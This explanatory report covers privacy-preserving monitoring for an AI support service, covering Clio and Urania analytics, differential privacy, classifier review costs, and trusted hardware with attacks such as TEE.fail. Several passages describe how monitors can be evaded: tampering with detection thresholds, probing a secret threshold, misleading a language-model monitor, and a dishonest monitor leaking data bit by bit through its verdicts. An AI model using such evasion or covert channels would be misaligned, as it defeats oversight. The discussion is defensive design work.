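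2. The software encrypts every entry about that customer with the customer's key.
3. It adds the encrypted entry to the chain and computes the hash from that version.
4. When the customer asks for erasure, staff delete the key and the link to the account.
5. The encrypted entry and its hash stay in place, so the rest of the chain still checks out.

The hash must cover the encrypted entry. If it covered the readable entry, someone could guess a short one, such as a refund amount, from the hash even after the company had deleted the key.

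A million 32-byte keys take up only 32 megabytes, so the company can use more than one per customer. If it encrypts each customer's conversation text with a new key every day, it can enforce the 30-day limit by deleting old keys. Refund records can have their own key, which the company keeps for a year. The company can enforce both limits this way even if the records are in write-once storage.

The method fails if a copy of the key survives. The most likely place for one is a backup, so the company should keep backups of the key store for only a short time. Deleting the key also leaves readable copies of the log elsewhere, such as in an analyst's notes, a search index or training data. An intruder who copied both the log and the key before the key was deleted can still read that log. Encryption also doesn't hide when an entry was made or roughly how long it was. Someone might also break the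 encryption, although this is unlikely with a modern method and a properly random key.

The GDPR doesn't say whether deleting the key counts as erasing the data. A company could argue that it does, because the law protects only information about people who could be identified by means reasonably likely to be used, and nobody is likely to decrypt the entry. A regulator could answer that the company still holds the customer's data and has only made it very hard to read. The company should tell customers plainly how it erases their data, and put as little as possible in the log.

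Deleting a key can also destroy evidence. The New York stipulation keeps the parties bound by the American rule on lost electronic evidence, so a company that deletes keys during a lawsuit could face penalties. A fraudster who had used the secret refund code could also request erasure the next day, which would make the conversation containing the code unreadable. Before deleting a key, the company should check for an open investigation or legal hold and require two people to approve the deletion. The GDPR's exception for legal claims may allow it to keep the entries it needs.

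### Protecting the detection rules

Even a perfect log is little use if someone has raised the monitor's refund threshold so high that suspicious refunds no longer trigger an alert. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to approve any change to the filters that screen training data, and recording all changes in a tamper-proof log. The same precautions suit the rules of a live monitor.

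At the support company, two people would sign each new set of rules, and the monitor would not load them without both signatures. The monitor must also check the version number. Otherwise an intruder could reinstall last year's rules, which still have valid signatures but may contain a higher threshold. Each flag should record which version produced it, so that investigators can later tell which rules the monitor was applying.

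Few people need to know the thresholds. An employee can review a flagged refund without knowing that the limit is $500. Banerjee and Aarne suggest similarly dividing knowledge of training-data filters between teams, but they warn that this slows work down, may make the filters worse and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. That concentration would be a particular problem in a small company. If only two people know the rules, one of them may be the insider the company is worried about, so rule changes need signatures and a log as well as secrecy.

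Fraudsters can also discover a secret threshold. If refunds above it take noticeably longer, a fraudster can find any threshold up to $1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. The company can make this knowledge less useful by having staff review a random 5 per cent of smaller refunds. If twenty people a day each claimed $490, reviewers would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one of those claims on the first day, and about a 95 per cent chance within three days.

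If the monitor is a language model, the text it reviews may have been written to mislead it, so its judgement shouldn't be the only check on a refund.

The company also needs to know that its alarms still work. Staff can plant test conversations that should set off each rule, keeping them as secret as the bad samples they plant to test a training-data filter. The tests should look like ordinary conversations, arrive at unpredictable times and use accounts that can't receive money. Staff must also keep the tests out of the training data and the company's statistics.

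If staff plant ten tests a day and an intruder deletes half of all flags at random, all ten test flags will survive on only about one day in a thousand. But if the intruder deletes only the flags on the fraudsters' own refunds, the planted tests will all pass. The hash chain will still reveal those deletions, provided the monitor adds each flag to the chain immediately and the company has sent out the hash before the intruder acts.

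A test alarm should go all the way to the person on duty, because if it sits unread for two days, a real one probably would too. One participant in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly.

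## Measuring use without exposing users

Most of what the support company wants to learn from its logs is about groups of customers, such as what they ask about and whether a new kind of complaint is spreading. If software reads the conversations and reports only totals, no employee has to read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the system Anthropic built for this, also called Clio.

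### How Clio works

Clio turns conversations into descriptions of groups in five steps:

1. **Extracting features.** A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software computes simpler features, such as the number of messages.
2. **Grouping.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts them into groups, often thousands of them.
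3. **Dropping small groups.** The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit private details.
5. **Checking.** A model grades each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the software removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

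Suppose a customer writes, "I'm Maria Lopez, I've lost my job and I can't pay for my kettle this month." The first model might reduce this to "asks to delay a payment after losing a job". An analyst would see only a group called "Requests for more time to pay" and its size.

Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories so that analysts can browse them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so the support company could process its million daily conversations for roughly $490 a day at 2024 prices.

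### Clio's tests in 2024

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right subject, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent, partly because the model tended to avoid writing or describing such material. People also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96 per cent of them accurate.

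For the privacy test, a model graded the output of each stage for 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, 1.5 per cent of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test could count only the private details that the grading model detected. That model was right on 98 per cent of a separate set of 1,237 examples with fictional private details. The test also probably covered few groups. Tamkin and colleagues use 100 conversations per group in their cost estimate, and at that size 5,000 conversations make about 50 groups. Finding no leaks in 50 groups is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6 per cent.

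### Anthropic Insights and outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to let outsiders study its users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the researchers only grouped results and totals. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

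The researchers couldn't check such a result by reading the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one. If the support company asked "What did the agent do wrong?", it could get a chart showing a million mistakes a day, so the question needs to allow the answer "nothing". The appendix also says that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to the topics of conversations, so they don't support claims about users' emotions or the model's conduct.

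Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

### Why a minimum group size is no guarantee

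Suppose the support company also answers questions for a landlord's tenants, and never publishes a count below 50. On 1 May, it reports that 71 tenants said in April that they were too ill to work. Two days later, it erases one tenant's records at her request and publishes a corrected April report with a count of 70. The landlord's office forwarded the erasure request, so the landlord knows it came from Maria. He subtracts one count from the other and learns that Maria said she was too ill to work.

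Both counts were well above the minimum. Raising the minimum to 60 would not have prevented the leak, which came from the change between the reports rather than the size of either group.

A single report can also expose a hidden count. In Anthropic's example, 70 per cent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 per cent show medium. The report omits the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can infer that the one remaining conversation belongs there. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. It also argues that combining studies isn't an effective way to identify people, because each study uses its own random sample and time window.

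A minimum group size also protects users only if the members are real, separate people. If an attacker can add fake conversations, a group of 50 might contain only one real user. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested such an attack in *CLIOPATRA*, running their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn their disease.

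With Claude models running the system on 1,000 conversations, the group descriptions revealed the disease of 17 per cent of targets, and the attacker was right every time. With another company's models, the figure was 65 per cent. Larger samples gave more protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against 26 per cent of targets in a sample of 1,000, but only 2 per cent in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues also found that automatic privacy checks missed major leaks.

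Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or dates, and enough of them would have to be picked in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. The results would then have to pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance. They also argue that a privacy audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one. Anthropic is probably right that its live system would be hard to attack this way, but that depends on traffic staying high and study plans staying secret, and both can change.

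### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit one person's influence on a published result, whatever else an attacker knows. Let M be the randomised method, x a dataset, and x′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, give the standard definition, which requires that for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results E:

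Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here Pr means "the probability that", and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. The last term, δ, is a small allowance for failure and is zero in the simplest version.

At an epsilon of 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Maria's record as without it. The limit rises to 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1 and to about 22,000 times at an epsilon of 10. If the landlord thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Maria's record was in the count, a report with an epsilon of 1 could raise that to at most 73 per cent.

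To publish a count at epsilon 1, the company can add Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4, and 95 per cent of the time it moves the count by less than 3. This much noise is enough because adding or removing one conversation changes the count by at most 1. The landlord might see 69.6 in the first report and 71.2 in the second, which would tell him very little about Maria.

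The same noise matters much more for small counts than for large ones. If 1,000 people ask about refunds in a day, the published figure will nearly always be between 997 and 1,003, which is accurate enough for business decisions. If 3 people mention an electric shock from a kettle, the published figure could easily be anything from 0 to 6.

A published count of 3 could also come from a topic nobody mentioned. The company can publish counts for many topics at once without weakening the guarantee, as long as each conversation belongs to only one topic. But if 1,000 of those topics are empty, noise alone will give about 25 of them a count of 3 or more, and the company can't tell those counts from the one produced by real reports of electric shocks.

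### Thirty daily reports

Each additional report about the same people weakens the protection. Suppose the company published the April count 30 times, with fresh noise each time. Anyone could average the 30 figures, which would reduce the noise's standard deviation from 1.4 to about 0.26. The average would usually be close enough to the true count to tell 70 from 71.

Basic composition, the simplest rule for combining reports, adds their epsilons, so thirty reports at epsilon 1 can total 30. At that level, a result could be about 10 trillion times as likely with a person's data as without it, so the guarantee means almost nothing.

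A person's total privacy loss, measured by epsilon, depends on how often they appear in the data. If each daily report has an epsilon of 1 and covers only that day's conversations, a customer who writes once in the month affects one report and has a total epsilon of 1. A customer who writes every day affects all 30 reports and may have a total epsilon of 30. Frequent customers, who may have told the company the most about themselves, therefore get the weakest protection.

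The company could instead set a total epsilon of 1 for the month and divide it equally between the days. This would raise the standard deviation of each daily count to about 42, so a count of 1,000 would still be useful but a count of 50 would not. Publishing one monthly report at epsilon 1 would keep the standard deviation at 1.4, but the company might hear about a faulty kettle several weeks late. The company would also have to count at most one conversation per customer each month, because a frequent customer could otherwise change the count by more than 1.

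### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give Clio a formal guarantee, because its output is free text and not numbers. Urania, a method that Google researchers published in 2025, gets round this by never letting the model that writes the descriptions see the conversations. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another model converts the summary into numbers, much as in Clio.
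2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centre of each group. The software assigns every conversation to its nearest centre, but doesn't publish the assignments.
3. It adds noise to each group's size and skips the group if the result is too small.
4. A language model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common.
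5. A language model writes a description from those keywords alone.

Even if the first model left Maria's name in a summary, it couldn't appear in the final description unless it was on the keyword list. The last model might misinterpret the keywords, but nothing it does with them can weaken the privacy guarantee. Clio's protection depends on how well its models follow instructions, while Urania's depends on the noise and the limit of five keywords per conversation.

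Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of about a million chatbot conversations. Clio's code isn't public, so they compared Urania with a simplified imitation of Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee. The total epsilons below follow from basic composition and include 1 for checking group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Epsilon for grouping | Epsilon for keywords | Total epsilon | Topics captured | AI judge preferred the private description |
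|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% | 64% |
| No noise | – | – | No limit | 91% | – |

Without noise, Urania captured 91 per cent of the topics that the imitation of Clio found, so most of the loss at the stronger settings comes from the noise. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, the number of groups fell by only 11 per cent, but the share of topics captured fell by 36 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

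The AI judge's preference for the private descriptions is weak evidence of their quality, because both kinds of description averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately.

The privacy settings are also weaker than their names suggest. Even "high privacy", with a total epsilon of 5, allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. This is the worst case, and a real attacker would probably learn much less. Urania also protects each conversation separately rather than everything a person has written, so its guarantee weakens for frequent users, as the guarantee for the daily counts does.

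Google has since applied the method to people's requests to Nano Banana, its image generator, because users' pictures often show themselves or their families (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). *SHIP* (2026) presents a newer method with a formal guarantee and compares it with Urania. According to the paper, earlier methods mostly count each attribute separately, so the support company could learn how many customers wrote in French and how many wanted refunds, but not how many did both. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes another Google system, which adds the noise inside protected hardware.

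### Why statistics can't stop one attacker

A differentially private report can't reveal a single attacker, because the guarantee protects attackers as well as everyone else. Suppose the company's alarm depends only on a daily report at epsilon 1 and goes off by mistake on 1 per cent of days. If one customer types the secret refund code, the chance of an alarm that day can rise to at most 2.7 per cent, however the company designs the alarm.

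A large attack could still show up in the statistics. If 5,000 people claimed the same refund in one day, the count would rise sharply, and staff would know something was wrong. But they couldn't tell from the statistics which accounts to block.

Anthropic therefore runs a different version of Clio for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, only a few authorised staff can see the results.

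The safety version found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of those conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a spam network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. Even this version looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

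To catch a single attacker, the company has to check every conversation, and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and an automatic classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms;
- 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 false alarms.

The classifier judges 99.9 per cent of conversations correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its flags is correct. If a person spent three minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take about 50 hours a day. Over a year, reviewers would read about 365,000 harmless conversations.

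### Reading fewer innocent conversations

The company can send flagged conversations to a second automatic check before anyone reads them. This check handles only about 1,000 conversations a day, so it can use a slower and more expensive model. If it confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones, about 8 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones remain. Reviewers would need about 3 hours to read them, instead of 50 hours for the full set.

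Those figures assume that the second check is still fairly accurate on the conversations that the first got wrong. If both models mistake the same kind of harmless text for an attack, the second will confirm many more false alarms. The second check will work better if it uses different evidence, such as the customer's order history. Staff should also read a few randomly chosen conversations that it cleared, because otherwise they won't learn what it misses.

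The company can also run the classifier on fewer conversations. If it is looking only for refund fraud, and 2 per cent of conversations lead to a refund, it needs to check only 20,000 a day. At the same error rate, that would produce about 20 false alarms, and the check would still cover every successful fraud. This works only when the harm leaves a record outside the conversation, as a refund does. A customer who asks the model how to hurt someone may leave no such record.

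Developers can group flagged conversations to find what causes false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. The classifiers also wrongly flagged programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A developer can retrain the classifier on invented examples of each type. Exempting CVs would be risky, because an attacker could disguise a harmful request as a CV.

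Redaction removes personal details before a reviewer sees the text. It reduces what reviewers learn about each customer but not the number of conversations they read, and software often misses personal details. When Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's first step with an older Claude model, the summaries revealed the person's gender in 53 per cent of cases and their age in 22 per cent, despite instructions to leave out identifying details.

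Redaction can also remove evidence of tampering. The secret code "kx7q2m9d" looks like an ordinary order number, so software might delete it, and the reviewer would see what seems to be a normal refund request. The company could instead replace each number with a consistent label, so that a reviewer would notice the same label in several unrelated conversations.

Access limits restrict who can read conversations and where. At Anthropic, only a few designated members of the safety team may read conversations flagged for breaking its rules, and they do so in a secure environment. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone, because some members of a suspicious group may be innocent. Removing all human reviewers would stop people from reading private conversations, but it would also wrongly block more customers. Rao and colleagues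 list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

The table compares these measures using the same assumptions. Each row shows one measure added to the original classifier.

| Measure | Harmful conversations found, out of 10 | Harmless conversations people read each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 | About 1,000 | Reviewers read over 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one |
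| Second automatic check | 8 | About 50 | Both checks may make the same mistakes |
| Checking only conversations that led to refunds | 9, if all 10 are refund fraud | About 20 | Misses every other kind of harm |
| Redaction | 9 or fewer | About 1,000, with some details hidden | Misses private details and may hide evidence |
| Limited reviewer access | 9 | About 1,000, seen by fewer people | One of the few reviewers may be dishonest |

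The support company should combine them. For refund fraud, it can check only conversations that led to a refund, then apply the second check to the ones it flags, which would leave about one false alarm a day. For threats and other harms that exist only in the text, it still has to scan every conversation, so the second check, redaction and strict access matter most there. In both cases, the software can hold a suspicious refund or pause an account until a reviewer reads the conversation, so that the delay doesn't let the attacker finish.

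## Running monitors where the operator cannot see the data

With redaction and access limits, the support company still holds its customers' text, so customers have to trust it to follow its own rules. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a machine, can replace part of that trust with a check. The processor encrypts the area's memory and stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. A monitor running there can read a conversation and give the company only a result.

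Customers need a way to know that the company is running its monitors where it cannot see their data. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, lets a customer's phone check that software before sending anything.

### How a phone checks a server

Suppose Maria Lopez, the customer who can't pay for her kettle, is about to send her message. Her phone and the company's server go through these steps:

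| Step | What happens | What Maria has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure | The server's hardware hashes the software as it loads into the protected area | The chip's maker built hardware that measures honestly, and the hash covers everything that affects the software's behaviour |
| 2. Sign | The phone sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the hash with its secret key | Nobody has copied the chip's key |
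| 3. Compare | The phone checks the signature, then looks for the hash in a public list of approved software | Her phone checks properly, and somebody competent has examined the software behind the hash |
| 4. Send | The phone encrypts the message so that only the protected area can open it | The hardware keeps other programs out, and the approved software doesn't pass the message on |

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed statement as a formula:

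σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's secret key and the nonce is the phone's random number. The number has to be new each time, or the company could replay a statement that the chip signed before someone changed the software. The signed statement should also include the key that the phone will use to encrypt the message. Otherwise the company could show Maria's phone a genuine statement and then give it a different key that lets the company read the message.

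Attestation identifies the software a server is running but doesn't show whether that software is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. If the approved version copies every message to an unprotected log, attestation will still confirm that the server is running that version.

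### Google's private analytics

Noisy statistics protect customers only if the company really adds the noise. Google's system for studying the use of generative AI, which Cheu and colleagues describe, lets outsiders check this. Google has used it to learn what people record with Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. It works as follows:

1. The phone prepares a message containing only the data that the study needs. It checks a public transparency log for two things: the software of a key service, which runs in its own protected area, and an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process the data and their privacy settings. The phone then encrypts the message and uploads it with the policy attached.
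2. Google's ordinary servers store and move the encrypted upload but can't open it. The key service gives a decryption key only to protected programs that match the policy.
3. Inside a protected area, Google's Gemma model reads one transcript and assigns it a topic. The software then resets the model completely, so nothing from one transcript can affect the next.
4. Other protected programs limit how much each upload can contribute, add up the results and then add noise.
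5. Google's analysts receive the noisy totals for each topic.

The key service checks the other programs on the phone's behalf, so the phone can upload its data before the analysis starts. The service also tracks how often each upload has contributed to a result, which stops Google from repeating the analysis and averaging away the noise, as in the example of thirty reports on the same customers. If Google restarted the service to erase this record, the restart would also destroy the keys that decrypt the uploads.

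Even the choice of a setting can leak somebody's data. The system limits how many topics each upload may count towards, basing the limit on the 83rd percentile of the uploads. Suppose an attacker mixes Maria's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 count towards one topic and 17 towards two. When the uploads are sorted by number of topics, the 83rd has one topic if Maria's has one, and two if hers has two, so the exact percentile would reveal her number. To prevent this, Google also adds noise when it calculates the percentile.

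Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Google can confirm that it deletes uploads on time. Encrypted file sizes, program timing and memory use patterns may also leak information. As with Urania, the privacy guarantee is weaker for people who contribute often.

The access policy also doesn't specify the prompt given to Gemma. Google supplies it when the analysis runs, so Google could ask which transcripts mention an illness. This is acceptable for totals, because the noise limits what anyone can learn about a single upload whatever the prompt, but it would not be acceptable for a monitor that reports on individuals.

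### Apple's and Google's private assistants

Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute handle requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Both companies say that only the user can read the data, but they have given outsiders different ways to check this.

An Apple device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match software in a public transparency log. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* to publish every production version of the software within 90 days of logging it. A bad version could therefore handle requests for weeks before researchers could examine it, but Apple couldn't remove it from the log unnoticed. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can also check the log's consistency and run each version on a Mac.

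Google at first gave outsiders less to verify. Its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (November 2025) said the company was publishing hashes of its server software, but people can't learn what software does from its hash. Google's internal systems checked the servers' attestations against internal reference values and gave approved servers a key. Users' devices then checked that a server controlled that key.

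Google also paid the security firm NCC Group for a review that took 100 person-days. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the design gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could still expose users' data by making its central task manager authorise a modified server that sends copies elsewhere. The review didn't cover users' phone apps or the AMD platform that protects many of the servers. The reviewers found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' internet addresses might identify them in some conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a request to a person.

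The gap between the two companies has since narrowed. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Google also plans to let the service keep users' information between tasks, with the decryption keys held only on their devices. Until now the service has erased everything when a task ended, so a break-in would have exposed only the data being processed at the time. With memory, software that misbehaved during one request might have access to months of a user's history.

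Google designed the AI chips that run its service, and Apple's service originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Anderson and colleagues say that users have no practical way to avoid trusting the hardware's maker, who could build in a way to copy data out. Google's analytics system is stronger in this respect because it runs on processors from other companies and assumes only that those companies don't collude with Google. Google has also announced TPU 8tx, a protected version of its AI chips for cloud customers. It uses AMD processors to extend the protected area to Google's chips, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that key security details remain unpublished.

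| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| What the user's device checks | The server's measurements against a public log | In 2025, that the server controls a key Google gives to approved servers. Google has since announced direct checks of the software. |
| What outsiders can examine | Every production version, some source code, and a copy they can run themselves | In 2025, hashes and a summary of the audit. Google added a public software record in 2026. |
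| How it hides who sent a request | A relay run by another company, and single-use credentials | A relay run by another company, and anonymous tokens |
| How it limits abuse | The credentials show that a request is authorised | A separate server limits each device's requests, and protected software filters the replies |

Google's filter checks each reply for copyrighted material and violations of company policy, and it can block replies that fail. The request doesn't include the user's identity, so Google shouldn't be able to tell who sent it. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, and only pre-specified measurements can leave them. As described, neither service could search one person's past requests for a pattern or connect several accounts making the same suspicious request. Anthropic found a spam network by making that kind of connection, so these privacy protections can make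 some abuse harder to detect.

### Counting what a monitor lets out

The support company needs to act on individual accounts, so it can't copy either design exactly. It could run a misuse monitor in a protected area and link each verdict to an account. The main model would have to run in a protected area too, or the company could read the conversations in the main model. The refund software would still have data on who receives money and how much.

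How much privacy this gives depends on what the monitor can send out. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. If only one conversation in 1,000 gets a "yes", the average is about 0.011 bits per verdict, because nearly all verdicts are the expected "no".

| What leaves the protected area | Most it can carry per conversation | Most it can carry for 1,000,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
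| Yes or no | 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits | 375 kilobytes |
| A score from 1 to 100 | 6.6 bits | 830 kilobytes |
| A 100-word explanation, stored as ordinary text | About 4,800 bits | 600 megabytes |

Maria's message, "I'm Maria Lopez, I've lost my job and I can't pay for my kettle this month", is 75 characters long, including the full stop. A 100-word explanation is long enough to contain it eight times.

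The company could ask another model to remove private details from explanations. Similarly, Duddu and He train a model to avoid repeating sensitive text, then have a second component inside the protected area check each output and paraphrase anything that reveals the text. They report negligible leakage, with performance on other tasks falling by less than 6 percentage points. But this protection depends on a model recognising what is sensitive, whereas a few lines of ordinary software can restrict outputs to yes or no by rejecting everything else.

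The company can easily get round the one-bit limit if it can ask new questions about the same conversation. The secret refund code "kx7q2m9d" is one of about 2.8 trillion possible codes, so 42 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. The key service should therefore release each conversation's key for only one verdict, under a fixed set of rules.

A dishonest monitor could also hide one person's text in its verdicts on other people's conversations. Maria's 75-character message takes up 600 bits, so the monitor could store it and leak one bit in each of its next 600 verdicts. Resetting the monitor after every conversation, as Google does with Gemma, prevents this. A verdict's timing can also leak information. If it could arrive at any of eight distinguishable times, the delay could reveal up to three more bits, so the software should release every verdict after the same delay.

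Customers also need to know what the one bit means, because it could reveal whether a refund request is fraudulent or whether the customer belongs to a trade union. Publishing the monitor's rules would tell fraudsters how to avoid them, so the company could keep the rules secret and publish the software that limits the output and resets the monitor. That software would load only rules that an outside auditor had read and signed. Anyone could then check that the output is limited to one bit, but customers would have to trust the auditor about what that bit means.

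The company still has to decide what to do about a "yes". If it ran both automatic checks from the previous section inside the protected area, about 58 conversations a day would get a "yes", but only 8 would be harmful. Staff couldn't tell which 8 without reading the text, and automatic bans would punish about 50 innocent people a day.

For refunds, the software can hold the payment and invite the customer to release the conversation to a reviewer. An innocent customer has a reason to agree, and one who refuses doesn't get an automatic refund. For a threat of violence, the company can't wait for permission. The access policy could let two named reviewers open a flagged conversation together, with a public count of how often they do so. They would read about 50 innocent conversations a day, but the hardware would stop them from opening any that weren't flagged.

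### Attacks with a device on the memory

All of this depends on the hardware keeping protected data secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected areas: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to the machine. The costs below are the researchers' own figures.

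| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP |

TEE.fail matters most for AI. According to SecurityWeek, the other two attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, while Intel's and AMD's latest protected areas use DDR5. TEE.fail exploits the chips' deterministic memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted result for the same data in the same place, according to SC Media. Someone who watches the encrypted traffic can look for repetitions and use them to work out secrets.

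Those secrets include attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted some from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, and also used them to bypass the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a protected one running the approved software. Maria's phone would accept the statement and send her message to that computer, so a single compromised server could endanger people whose data never reached it.

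AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan any either. This is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre and worries about other people's software. But it is a poor fit for a system meant to keep data from its own operator, because the operator can usually open the server. If the support company rented protected machines from a large cloud provider, its own staff couldn't touch the hardware. Its customers would be safer, though they would still have to trust the provider.

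Attackers have also broken protected areas with software alone. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on the integrity of AMD's protected areas, and a flaw in AMD's signature checks that let malicious microcode (the low-level code that controls a processor) load. Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with updates, so a phone should also check that the server has them, although TEE.fail worked despite the latest updates.

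Apple's Private Cloud Compute treats a physical attacker as a threat. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it with a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Only a small group of servers can decrypt each request, and that group is chosen without using the sender's identity. Someone who broke into one server could read a small share of requests but couldn't target a particular user's.

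In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers there use Intel TDX, NVIDIA's protected AI chips and Titan, a Google security chip. TEE.fail undermined the Intel and NVIDIA technologies. As extra precautions, Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports, any component that could leak user data needs attestations that rest on at least two independent manufacturers, and Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the service. A key stolen from one manufacturer's chip therefore shouldn't be enough to pass these checks, and a machine missing from the record shouldn't be able to join.

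These precautions should make a TEE.fail-style attack much harder for an outsider or a single employee. They protect less well against Google itself, which makes Titan and controls the buildings. Apple planned to add the protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them.

### Encrypted and split computation

Cryptography can in principle protect data without requiring trust in any chip. In homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted data and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. In multi-party computation, several organisations each hold a scrambled share of the data, and nobody can read the data unless enough of them collude.

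Both methods are far too slow for the support company. Anderson and colleagues say that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle, such as making a digital signature. According to Duddu and He, running generative models cryptographically reportedly takes hundreds of seconds per token.

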